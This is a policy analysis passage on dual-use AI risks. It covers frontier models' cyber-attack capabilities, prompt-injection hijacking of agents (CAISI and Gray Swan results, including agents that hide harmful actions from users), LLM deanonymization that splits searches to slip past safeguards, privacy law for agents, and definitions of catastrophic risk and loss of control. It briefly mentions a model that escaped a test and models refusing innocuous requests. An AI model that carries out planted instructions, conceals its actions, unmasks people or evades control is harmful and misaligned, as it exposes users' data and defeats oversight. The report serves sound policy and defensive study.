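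The evidence on unknown flaws in real systems is more mixed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside testing company Irregular, reports results on real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to difficulty. Neither solved a challenge in the top category, "Elite", so even the strongest models probably cannot yet break into every system they target.

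### Claude Mythos

Many governments first took the subject seriously because of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. The consultancy Airbus Protect (2026) describes it as a model built for advanced security work, including searching for zero-days (vulnerabilities not yet known to the software's maker) and autonomously writing exploits for them. Anthropic claimed the model had an unprecedented ability to carry out complex, multi-stage attacks. The company gave access only to a limited group of defensive partners, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

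A developer's claims about its own product need outside support, and those about Claude Mythos Preview had a fair amount. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level narrow tasks, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, but it did not complete Cooling Tower, a range that simulates industrial equipment. This failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems it had to cross first.

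XBOW also tested the model. Johnson reports that XBOW found it exceptionally good at reasoning about source code, but that its performance dropped markedly when it had no live site to work on. The model was also better at finding vulnerabilities than at exploiting them, which is somewhat reassuring because defenders only need to find and patch them.

In August Anthropic published an experiment in which agents built on two models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, searched 15 open-source projects for vulnerabilities. Agents that worked separately on their own parts of the code found 21 with 6.5 million tokens. Agents that shared information and coordinated found 266 with 27 million, almost thirteen times as many vulnerabilities for about four times the tokens. Such a group could find old flaws for open-source maintainers to fix or for attackers to stockpile. The experiment measured only how many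 flaws the agents found in code and did not test them against a defended network.

Sources disagree on whether Mythos was a break with earlier progress. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports a February 2026 estimate by UK AISI that the length of cyber tasks frontier models could complete with 80% reliability, measured in human working time, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 significantly exceeded that trend, although UK AISI could not tell whether they marked a single jump or a new, faster trend. In *The AI Security Landscape*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sees no sudden jump and cites a forecast from early 2025 that turned out about right. But that forecast concerned a test of ordinary software engineering. UK AISI has better evidence on this point because it measured cyber tasks directly.

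Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of UK AISI's simulated attacks, which the institute took as a sign that gains in cyber capability were not confined to one family of models.

### Cheaper models

For most organisations, the abilities of mid-priced models may matter more than those of Mythos. Johnson describes an August 2026 report by XBOW on models such as GLM-5.2, Grok 4.5, Opus 4.7 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. Six months earlier, models of this class had struggled with moderately complex agentic tasks, and open models would lose track of long ones. By August, models of this class could largely complete such tasks. Albert Ziegler, XBOW's head of AI, argued that these models don't need to match frontier models to matter. Once a model is good enough to be useful, he said, a low price lets people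 run it for longer or more often, and it may then outperform a better model.

By UK AISI's figures, a run on The Last Ones with 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model. An attacker could buy about seventy runs with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.6, but the extra runs don't help if the model always fails at the same step. V4-Pro got less far on the range than Sonnet 4.5, which was already behind the frontier when Anthropic released it. Ziegler's argument is therefore convincing for tasks that a cheap model can sometimes do, such as finding a flaw in a website, but doubtful for long attacks. XBOW sells AI security testing and benefits from interest in the subject, but the government results are consistent with its main finding. The main limitation of both sets of results is that nobody was defending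 the targets.

### Documented misuse

In autumn 2025 Anthropic reported what it considered the first large-scale espionage campaign conducted almost entirely by AI. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) recounts that case and adds another, based on unconfirmed reports, in which suspected Chinese actors used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country in August 2026. Booz Allen is a consultancy that wants the United States to speed up its work on AI for attack and defence. A developer can see what its own model did in such a campaign but little of the victim's defences, so its threat reports are good evidence that attackers hand work to agents but weaker evidence that agents defeat good security. In the July 2026 intrusion into the AI platform Hugging Face, the model involved had escaped from a test, so the incident was not this kind of misuse.

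The NCSC has a wider view because it hears from victims in many sectors. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) still reported record numbers of patches but no comparable rise in attacks. On 24 November, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers had taken agent software written for authorised security testing and connected it to cheap open models, or to closed models through illegal resellers. One such tool, Artex, was reportedly used in an intrusion at the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

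These attacks were faster, cheaper and more thorough than those of people without such tools, but none of the weaknesses they exploited was new. The NCSC thinks standard good practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The tools are also noisy and so easy to detect, although future ones may not be. Real attackers have thus succeeded mostly against neglected systems, as the government tests would suggest. No attacks like Zero Energy are publicly known, but this is not very reassuring, because the models capable of them are only months old and their developers restrict this use.

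### The defender's window

Many of the policies in this field rest on an argument about timing. UK AISI describes the period between a capability's appearance in closed models and its appearance in open ones as time for defenders to prepare. The argument has three premises:

- Defenders get access to the strongest models before attackers do.
- In that time, they can find and repair the flaws that the models reveal.
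- Attackers' access lags far enough behind to leave the time needed.

The idea that defenders get access first is true of selected partners for a short time, but much less true of everyone else. Project Glasswing is the best support for it, since Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its chosen partners and withheld it from the public. But Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reports that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview's capabilities within about a month. Once a model is on sale, only its safeguards keep attackers from using its full ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreak requests (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions), up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but about one in twelve still got through. Defenders can also lose access, as they did when the June export order took Mythos 5 offline.

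The premise about repair is the weakest. Finding flaws has gone well. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, as saying that big suppliers now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in one update, and that the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand in a month. But somebody has to install each patch, and a hospital or factory cannot always restart its systems to do so. Attackers can also use a published patch to locate the flaw it fixes. Patches don't fix forgotten passwords or badly configured servers, which intruders regularly exploit. The recent attacks used familiar weaknesses, which suggests that many organisations had not fixed them despite having had time.

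Defenders also have less freedom to automate. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) argues that they cannot use AI in the same way as attackers. A defender whose agent crashes a server has caused the outage it was supposed to prevent, while an attacker loses little from the same mistake. David Chismon, who wrote the post in September, expected AI to benefit attackers more, at least in the short term, because autonomous defence was not mature enough to rely on. Rescorla also judges that AI currently favours attackers. SecurityBrief US reports that current frontier models fell well short of being able to defend a system alone in a benchmark by the security company Simbian, though Simbian sells products for this work.

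UK AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open models from most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. CAISI (2026) estimated a gap of about eight months for V4-Pro, but for capabilities in general rather than cybersecurity alone. Kimi K3 fits AISI's four-to-seven-month range, since its average of 17 steps on The Last Ones is close to that of Opus 4.6, which was five months old. K3 did complete The Last Ones once, only three months after Mythos Preview had done so.

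If the same lag applied to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in early September, an open model that can solve Zero Energy would appear between January and April 2027. UK AISI cautions that its estimate does not predict whether open models will reproduce the recent jumps, and Kimi K3's failure to produce any of the most severe exploits suggests that they may take longer. But the lag measures how long an open model takes to equal a closed one, and an attacker may need a much less capable model. The NCSC's cases show that cheap open models are already useful enough to attackers.

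The window helps companies that maintain widely used software and can issue a fix within weeks, but an organisation that takes half a year to install a fix gains little from it or from better discovery. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the NCSC's advice after Zero Energy, which is to expose less to the internet and patch within hours.

### The clearinghouse

The US government's main attempt to use the window is an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form one with the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Cyber Director. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities so that teams don't interfere with one another, confirm that reported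 flaws are real, decide which matter most, and help write and distribute patches. This order makes sense because, if AI can find hundreds of flaws in a project, its maintainers need to know which reports are mistaken and which flaws to fix first.

The White House launched the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle, twelve days after the deadline. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but does not order companies to make them. At launch, the administration had not said which agency would run it from day to day, how it would work with CISA's existing programmes or how it would protect sensitive data. Data protection is particularly important because a central list of serious, unpatched vulnerabilities would be an excellent target for a foreign intelligence service.

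Hsiao (2026) reported in *White House bets on AI clearinghouse to close gap* that analysts were already asking whether the scheme could get flaws fixed as well as found. A month later, experts told Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, that the government's promises were overblown, though the scheme could help organisations decide what to patch first. That seems fair, because Gold Eagle addresses maintainers' lack of attention but not how slowly everyone else installs patches.

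Other parts of the order do address users. It directs CISA to help agencies, local authorities and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. It also directs officials to look for existing grant money for AI vulnerability detection and to expand hiring of security specialists. A rural hospital may have nobody who could use a frontier model, so the specialists may help it more than access to one would.

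### Vetted access and the complaint from defenders

The wording of a cyber request often does not reveal whether an engineer or an intruder sent it, so developers have begun to check the person. In a vetted-access programme, users show who they are and what security work they do, and the developer relaxes some of the model's restrictions for them. Anthropic's Project Glasswing is open only to partners that the company selects, while OpenAI's programme is broader. On 7 May 2026, OpenAI extended access to GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security professionals, according to infosecge's *The AI cyber race* (2026). OpenAI also makes Astra refuse a wider range of cyber requests from accounts that it considers higher risk.

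Identity checks discourage people who fear being caught and make abuse easier to trace. They do less against a malicious professional, a stolen account or an honest customer's hijacked agent. The illegal resale of model access that the NCSC described shows that criminals can get access through other people's accounts.

Safeguards can obstruct legitimate work by people outside the programmes. The blogger qiaeru, in *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), complains that OpenAI released the model without the abilities that led to its risk rating, and that every leading developer now has a model the public may not use. An independent researcher, or the only IT employee of a small firm, may have a good reason to test a system but lack credentials that satisfy a developer. Rescorla notes that models sometimes refuse innocuous requests, which teaches honest users to rephrase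 and try again, as an attacker would. OpenAI's refusal rate of 91.5% covers only requests that the model ought to refuse, so it does not measure how often the model refuses legitimate ones.

Safeguards may also hinder defenders more than attackers. An attacker can switch to an open model such as Kimi K3. UK AISI and CAISI found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. A defender whose employer permits only approved American models does not have that option.

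Open models cannot yet do everything that closed models can. On ExploitBench, the strongest closed models produced the most severe kind of exploit about half the time, while the open model Kimi K3 never did. Withholding this ability from unverified users denies attackers something they cannot easily get elsewhere. It does little to hinder most defenders, who can usually fix a flaw without a finished exploit. Refusing to review code for flaws is much harder to justify, because open models already do this well and defenders need it every day. Developers would do best to base their restrictions on the gap between open and closed models and loosen them as open models catch up. Based on UK AISI's figures, that means revising them at least twice a year.

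## Information privacy and agents that can read, search and send

An agent often already has permission to read personal data, so it can harm people's privacy even if its model has no skill at hacking. An office assistant, for example, is of little use unless it can open the mail, and a customer-service agent needs the customers' records.

### One assistant, four harms

Suppose an accountant who works alone uses an agent that can read her mailbox, browse the web and send email in her name. It could harm people's privacy in four ways:

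- It leaks data that she gave it. She asks it to send a client the notes of a meeting, and it includes another client's debts.
- An attacker hijacks it. A stranger's email contains instructions meant for the agent, which then forwards her clients' tax returns to him.
- She uses it to profile somebody. An anonymous reviewer has criticised her firm, and she tells the agent to find out who it is.
- It gathers more than the task needs. To answer a question about one invoice it reads ten years of mail, and the company that runs the agent stores what it read.

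Each of the assistant's permissions looks fairly harmless by itself. If it could only read mail, a hostile message might make it give the user a misleading summary, but nothing would leave the mailbox. If it could only browse, it would encounter hostile pages but have no private information to reveal. If it could only send, it might embarrass her, but it would have no tax returns to attach. With all three permissions, a stranger could use an email or web page to make the assistant find her tax returns and send them to him.

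In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) recommends a rule of thumb borrowed from browser security, the "Rule of 2". An agent should do at most two of three things: process unvetted input, access sensitive information, and act automatically. If it reads unvetted input and can access sensitive data, a person has to supervise its actions. If it acts automatically on sensitive data, its inputs have to be trustworthy. If it acts automatically on unvetted input, it should have no access to personal data.

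The AEPD's example of a forbidden configuration is an agent that answers email automatically. A mailbox is risky because it holds private data and accepts text from anyone who knows the address. The accountant's assistant therefore breaks the rule through its email access alone, even if it never opens a browser. Removing its permission to send email would not fix this, because a browser also transmits data to the sites it visits.

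She could instead approve every outgoing message herself, but that would take up some of the time the assistant was supposed to save, and she might soon approve messages without reading them. The AEPD presents the rule only as a minimum for security. An agent that reads only trusted files satisfies the rule but can still send the wrong file to the wrong person.

### Leaks without an attacker

In July 2025, institutes from eight countries and the European Commission, working together as the International Network of Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2025), published a joint test of agents, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two unnamed models worked with simulated tools in nine languages. Some tasks were direct requests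 for another person's data, and some had an attacker's instruction hidden in a file. Others were ordinary requests with a trap, such as a request to publish a list of posts, one of which contained a password.

Human annotators passed the larger model on about 46% of all tasks and the smaller one on about 23%. On the leakage tasks, the pass rate for both models together was about 35%. The other 65% cannot all be counted as leaks, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or could not use the tools, as happened in around 30% of the harmless tasks in English. Each figure comes from a single run. These results are therefore better evidence that the agents were unreliable than of how often they leaked data.

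The Korean and Singaporean institutes followed it with a test that had no attacker. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, gave three unnamed models twelve routine office tasks. In one, the agent arranges a second meeting with another company and sends all attendees a summary of the first. The meeting notes mention that the agent's employer is considering suing the other company. The agent should remind its three colleagues of this without revealing it to the two outsiders.

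Each institute wrote six of the tasks, built its own test environment and ran all twelve tasks ten times with each model. Another model then graded each run against a list of yes-or-no criteria, some for doing the job correctly and some for handling the data safely. The table gives the share of runs that met every criterion.

| Model | Singapore's tasks, run by Singapore | Singapore's tasks, run by Korea | Korea's tasks, run by Singapore | Korea's tasks, run by Korea |
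|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (closed) | 17% | 15% | 21% | 20% |
| B (closed) | 58% | 35% | 36% | 32% |
| C (open weights) | 23% | 27% | 19% | 18% |

Many of these runs fell short only because the agent did part of the job badly. On data handling alone, the agent broke at least one safety criterion in 287 (42%) of the 678 runs the institutes could score. In some of those runs it disclosed information to the wrong person, while in others it committed lesser lapses, such as opening records the task did not require.

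Agents that did their work correctly did not always handle data safely. In one task, a pushy customer with a late delivery asks who the supplier is and what it charges. When Singapore ran this task, models A and C met every criterion for correctness but never completed a fully safe run. Model B handled data safely in all of Singapore's own runs of its tasks, but did the whole job correctly in only 58% of them. A company that checks only whether its agent finishes the work would miss most of these safety failures.

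Model B's result on the same six tasks fell from 58% to 35% when the other institute ran them, so none of these figures is a stable property of a model. The grading is also uncertain. Seah and colleagues had found that model judges disagreed with human annotators on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually more lenient. Baek and colleagues used narrower criteria to reduce this problem, but the true failure rate may still be somewhat higher than 42%.

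### Hijacking

Hijacking is possible because the model receives its user's request and any text it finds as one input. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes an early government attempt, from January 2025, to measure this risk. The testers used agents built on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the models most resistant to hijacking. They ran the agents in AgentDojo, a framework from ETH Zurich that simulates office, travel, messaging and banking tools. In each scenario, an agent working on a legitimate task reads text in which an attacker has planted instructions for a harmful one. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the harmful task.

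The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and UK AISI then developed new attacks for this model on some of the office tasks and tested them on others they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in the other three settings. The 11% rate measured resistance to existing attacks, so it offers little reassurance if real attackers can write new ones.

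CAISI also repeated its attacks for five tasks, which ranged from sending a stranger a harmless email to stealing files for ransom. The average success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% after 25. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance, at least one of 25 would almost certainly succeed. The average reached only 80% because some tasks were much harder to induce than others. Stealing files was among the harder tasks to induce, but it would also do the most damage.

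Later models resist attacks better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though it is hard to say by how much. The best public evidence on them comes from a competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with UK AISI and several AI developers. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from late 2025. An attempt normally counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and then concealed it in its reply to the user. There were 8,648 successes, and the success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants found at least one successful attack against every model, as CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also notes.

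The fall from 81% to single digits exaggerates the progress. The 81% is the success rate of one polished attack, while the competition's rates include all attempts, even beginners' attempts and first drafts. The requirement that the agent conceal the harmful action lowers those rates further. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but concealed it in only about half of those. If the accountant's agent admits that it sent a tax return to a stranger, she can warn the client, but the stranger still has the return.

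Dziemian and colleagues consider their rates an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because participants could read the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to induce. Real attackers usually know less, but they can keep using whatever works best. Attacks that had beaten a Claude or GPT model worked again at least half the time when the researchers repeated them on the same model. Even if each attack had only a 0.5% chance of success, independent of the others, the chance that at least one of 200 hostile emails succeeded would be 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%.

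The researchers also tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 worked on each of the others 44% to 81% of the time, but none of those that had worked on the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who finds a way past the strongest model can therefore expect it to work on many other models. The attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro, which is the clearest sign of progress between generations. But none of them had been designed for Gemini 3 Pro, and CAISI's experience in 2025 shows that designing attacks for a particular model can make a large difference.

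Resistance to attack depended more on who had trained a model than on how capable it was. The models' scores on a hard science test correlated only weakly with the attackers' success (r = −0.31), and the correlation was not statistically significant. Choosing the most capable model therefore does not remove the need to test the agent.

Gray Swan has repeated the competition through August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), with scenarios that include the theft of private data. The 13 models in the published study are about a year old, so their exact rates are a poor guide to the agents on sale today. Dziemian and colleagues draw more lasting advice from them, recommending defences outside the model that limit what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from steering it. The AEPD's rule is a simple version of this advice.

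### Profiling and re-identification

An agent may be able to profile people without access to private data. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of the forum Hacker News whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. They used a model to summarise each person's posts and remove names, links and account handles, then asked an agent with web search to identify each person. The agent named 226 people (67%) correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, so each correct identification cost roughly $1.50 to $6.

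These people had chosen to publish their identities, and someone who wants to stay anonymous is probably more careful, so Lermen and colleagues also tested their agent on people who had reason to expect anonymity. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about how they use AI, and 33 of them had talked about their past research. The agent correctly identified 9 of the 33, by the researchers' own judgement, since they had no list of names to check against. An earlier study by Li had identified 6 of 24 scientists from the same interviews by splitting the search into steps that the model's safeguards did not flag individually, which Lermen and colleagues did not need to do.

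A skilled investigator could have found all these people from the same clues in a few hours each. The agents reduce the work involved, which matters because pseudonyms have protected most people only as long as nobody would spend hours unmasking them. This makes less difference to a harasser with a single target, who could always spend an evening on the search, than to somebody with a list of thousands, such as a fraudster looking for victims or a government looking for critics.

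For long lists, the researchers built a fixed procedure in which models extract clues, search a database of candidates and compare the most likely ones. When set so that 99% of its answers were right, the procedure found 45% of the matches between Hacker News accounts and LinkedIn profiles. An adapted older method without language models found 0.1%. But every account in this experiment had a match. If many of the people on a list had no profile in the database, more of the answers would be wrong, and each wrong answer could lead to someone being blamed for a stranger's posts.

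Safeguards against this use are hard to design because the agent only searches, reads and compares, as it would for any research task. A model can refuse a plain request to unmask a critic, but a user can avoid making one by using Li's method. The AEPD expects a similar problem with research agents that read hundreds of websites on their own, since they can compile exhaustive reports on a person without any legal basis.

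### How data protection law fits agents

The main law on personal data in the European Union is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the United Kingdom has its own version, the UK GDPR. Both place most duties on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles the data on a controller's behalf. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) says in *Data protection and privacy risks* that an agent is not a legal entity and that organisations cannot blame it for their errors.

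In the example, the accountant is the controller of her clients' data, and the company that supplies the agent as an online service is normally her processor. Using her mail to train the supplier's models would be a new purpose, which might be lawful but would need its own legal basis. The AEPD determines such roles by asking what the relationship would be if a person did the same work. If an employee's agent books a hire car, the hire company is a controller in its own right, just as it would be if a secretary had booked the car by phone.

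Purpose limitation means that an organisation must decide what it wants personal data for, tell people, and keep to uses that they can reasonably expect. This is hard to apply to agents, which are attractive because users can give them vague goals. The ICO warns that organisations may define their purposes very broadly to cover anything an agent might do. "Answering clients' questions about their own tax returns" would limit the accountant's assistant far more than "dealing with correspondence", because it implies that the agent should open only the files of the client who asked.

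The purpose in turn determines how much data the agent may use. Under the principle of data minimisation, personal data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary". The ICO concludes that an organisation must not give an agent access to information just because it might be useful one day. The AEPD gives the example of an agent checking whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. Instead of downloading the whole list, the agent could ask the organiser about that one name. Similarly, the accountant's agent can search for an invoice number instead of reading the whole archive.

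Some of the companies and experts the ICO consulted objected that agents work better with more context and can do little without enough data and tools. That is true, but giving agents more access conflicts with good security as much as with the law. An agent cannot leak data it cannot reach, and a hijacker cannot make the agent send it. The ICO compares data minimisation to least privilege. Minimisation protects much less against profiling, because there the agent works from public pages.

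An agent's memory complicates compliance. If an agent stores details of one client's case to serve the next client better, it uses the first client's data for another purpose and may disclose it to the wrong person. The AEPD recommends keeping separate memories for separate purposes and deleting stored data after fixed periods. The controller must also be able to find a person's data in the agent's memory and logs, because people have the right to see it and, in many cases, to have it corrected or erased. The ICO gives the example of a lettings company whose agent assesses a prospective tenant using false information. The company may struggle to trace the error if the agent has drawn on a vast number of sources.

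Article 22 of the GDPR also gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. An agent that sorts the accountant's mail makes no such decision, but the lettings company's agent might if it rejected tenants by itself. Adding a human reviewer helps only if the reviewer has the time, training and information to disagree. The AEPD adds that a company cannot shift the blame for a badly designed system onto the person supervising it.

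These principles are binding, but how they apply to agents is partly unsettled. Mondaq's *Approaches of Turkish and International Authorities to Agentic AI* lists papers on agents that four data protection authorities published between November 2025 and March 2026. The ICO's paper gives early views and, as Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection* notes, is expressly not guidance. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, announced in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that it would publish joint guidelines with the European Commission in 2026 on how data protection law and the AI Act interact.

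The law is weakest against users who intend harm, because it works mainly through organisations that can be identified and have a reason to comply. A stalker with an agent is hard to identify and ignores any reason to comply. The GDPR also exempts purely personal or household activities, and the AEPD's guidance does not address domestic use. Someone who unmasks an anonymous critic out of curiosity and tells nobody may therefore not be covered by the law at all.

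### Whether privacy belongs in dual-use rules

The American dual-use rules do not list privacy as a danger. The examples in Executive Order 14110 do not include theft of personal data, Executive Order 14409 covers only cyber capabilities, and California's SB 53 addresses mass casualties and damage of at least a billion dollars. A model that could steal a million medical records might well fall under one of these rules, but because it could break into a hospital's computers, not because of the harm to privacy. The EU AI Act goes further, since its definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights.

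There is a reasonable case for adding privacy to dual-use rules. Re-identification is dual-use in the ordinary sense, because the search that exposes a fraudster can also expose a dissident or a woman hiding from a violent husband. Data protection law applies to whoever uses the agent, often after the harm is done, while the developer can test and restrict the model before release. In a country without a general data protection law, a dual-use rule might be the only one that applies.

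But most of the harms in this section depend on which files the agent can open and where it can send them, not on how powerful the model is. An old, cheap model with full access to a mailbox can leak more than the best model without it, and the competition found no clear link between a model's capability and its resistance to hijacking. A computing threshold would therefore often select the wrong models. For re-identification, a capability threshold would select too many, since any model that is good at research is probably good at finding people. Baek and colleagues are right that work on dual-use capabilities misses the leaks of everyday use, which is a reason to test agents for leaks, whatever model they run on.

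Data protection law is therefore better suited to dealing with leakage and over-collection, because it can regulate the permissions that cause them, and security tests of the whole agent are better suited to dealing with hijacking. The case for including large-scale re-identification in dual-use rules is much stronger, because it depends on the model's abilities and the people who would abuse it are the least likely to obey data protection law. Developers could test for it alongside cyber capabilities, measuring the share of people a model identifies, the share it names wrongly and the cost of each search. The agent experiments by Lermen and colleagues cost less than $2,000 in total, so cost should not stop developers from including such a test.

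## Public safety, weapons, infrastructure and loss of control

Lawmakers wrote most dual-use rules to prevent mass casualties and the failure of essential services, not breaches of privacy. They usually call this aim public safety, but the term covers different dangers in California, Brussels and Washington. California's definition of "catastrophic risk" is the most exact, and it is narrower than the phrase suggests.

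### Catastrophic risk in California

SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster that meets set criteria for size and cause. The risk may come from developing, using or deploying the model, or from storing it, since somebody could steal the weights.

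The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, presumably counting deaths and injuries together, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Property can be intangible, but a fall in share value does not count. All the harm must come from a single incident. An earlier draft set the casualty threshold at more than 100 deaths, according to a California Assembly analysis.

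In addition, the incident must involve the model doing one of these things:

- providing expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, in a way that is a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

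Suppose a criminal gang uses an agent to shut down a hospital network, approves each of its steps and causes 60 deaths. Read literally, the definition does not cover this attack, because the gang supervised the agent closely and the agent did not help with a weapon or evade anyone's control. The definition would cover the same attack by an unsupervised agent. A court might avoid that result by reading the oversight condition to count only oversight that restrains the agent. The Legislature's findings give some support for this reading, since they list AI-enabled hacking among the dangers and mention malicious use, but the definition itself does not include that qualification.

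The law also excludes three kinds of risk. The first two are risks from information that the public can already get, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model, and risks from lawful activity of the federal government. Amendments added these two exclusions and the rule on share values, according to a later California Assembly analysis. The third exclusion covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. An agent's scaffold is other software, so this exclusion could matter a great deal. But it does not help a developer whose model planned the attack and wrote the commands, even if another company built the scaffold that ran them.

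### Europe's list and Washington's

The safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, lists five types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Developers who sign the code must look for systemic risks of every type and always consider four specified risks. A systemic risk must be specific to the most capable models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through the companies and products that rely on those models, but the code sets no minimum number of victims.

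US federal policy has narrowed. In 2024, the *Public Safety* chapter of NTIA's report on open models covered both weapons and cyberattacks, but Executive Order 14409 covers only cyber capabilities. The Congressional Research Service sees an apparent shift from AI safety, such as making models respect human values, to AI security, such as protecting systems from attack.

| Danger | California SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | US Executive Order 14409 |
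|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Expert-level assistance | Attacks and accidents | Outside the test |
| Cyberattacks | Only without meaningful human oversight | Large-scale, sophisticated attacks, whoever directs them | Capabilities above a classified threshold |
| Loss of control | Model evades its developer or user | Humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model | Outside the test |
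| Manipulation of large populations or of powerful people | Not listed | Covered | Outside the test |
| Minimum harm | More than 50 casualties or $1 billion, in one incident | No fixed number | No published number |

The hospital attack therefore fits the European definition better than the Californian one. The European list also leaves more to judgement, and a developer may find it hard to know when it has looked for enough risks.

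### Public safety, national security and consumer protection

The same agent can fall under different authorities, depending on how a government describes the danger. California treats the danger as a public safety matter, so developers report to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, and the Attorney General enforces the law in court. Under this approach, the government's job is to learn of a danger early and limit the number of people hurt, whoever or whatever caused it.

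The federal order treats the issue as a matter of national security. According to the Congressional Research Service, the National Security Agency leads classified testing, and the Treasury leads the clearinghouse and the voluntary framework for disclosing models. These agencies know more about foreign hackers than an emergency office does, and they can handle secret evidence. But some of their partners also want to use the models. NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, directs the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. A government that both tests and buys models has a reason to prefer capable models to cautious ones.

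Consumer protection law covers how companies treat their customers. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general mainly enforce it. It suits cases such as an agent that overcharges thousands of people or a company that lies about its product's safety, because no single loss has to be large. The remedies can be severe, and NTIA mentions FTC cases that required companies to delete AI models. SB 53 borrows from this tradition by mentioning consumer protection in its findings and forbidding developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Consumer law is much less useful against a weapon, since the victims have usually bought nothing from the developer.

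### What the biology evidence shows

Biological weapons are on the Californian and European lists because a model might give more people the skill to make one. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI (77 people). The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests.

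Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to grow cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a type of virus commonly used in laboratories. They received no protocols and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each had come from.

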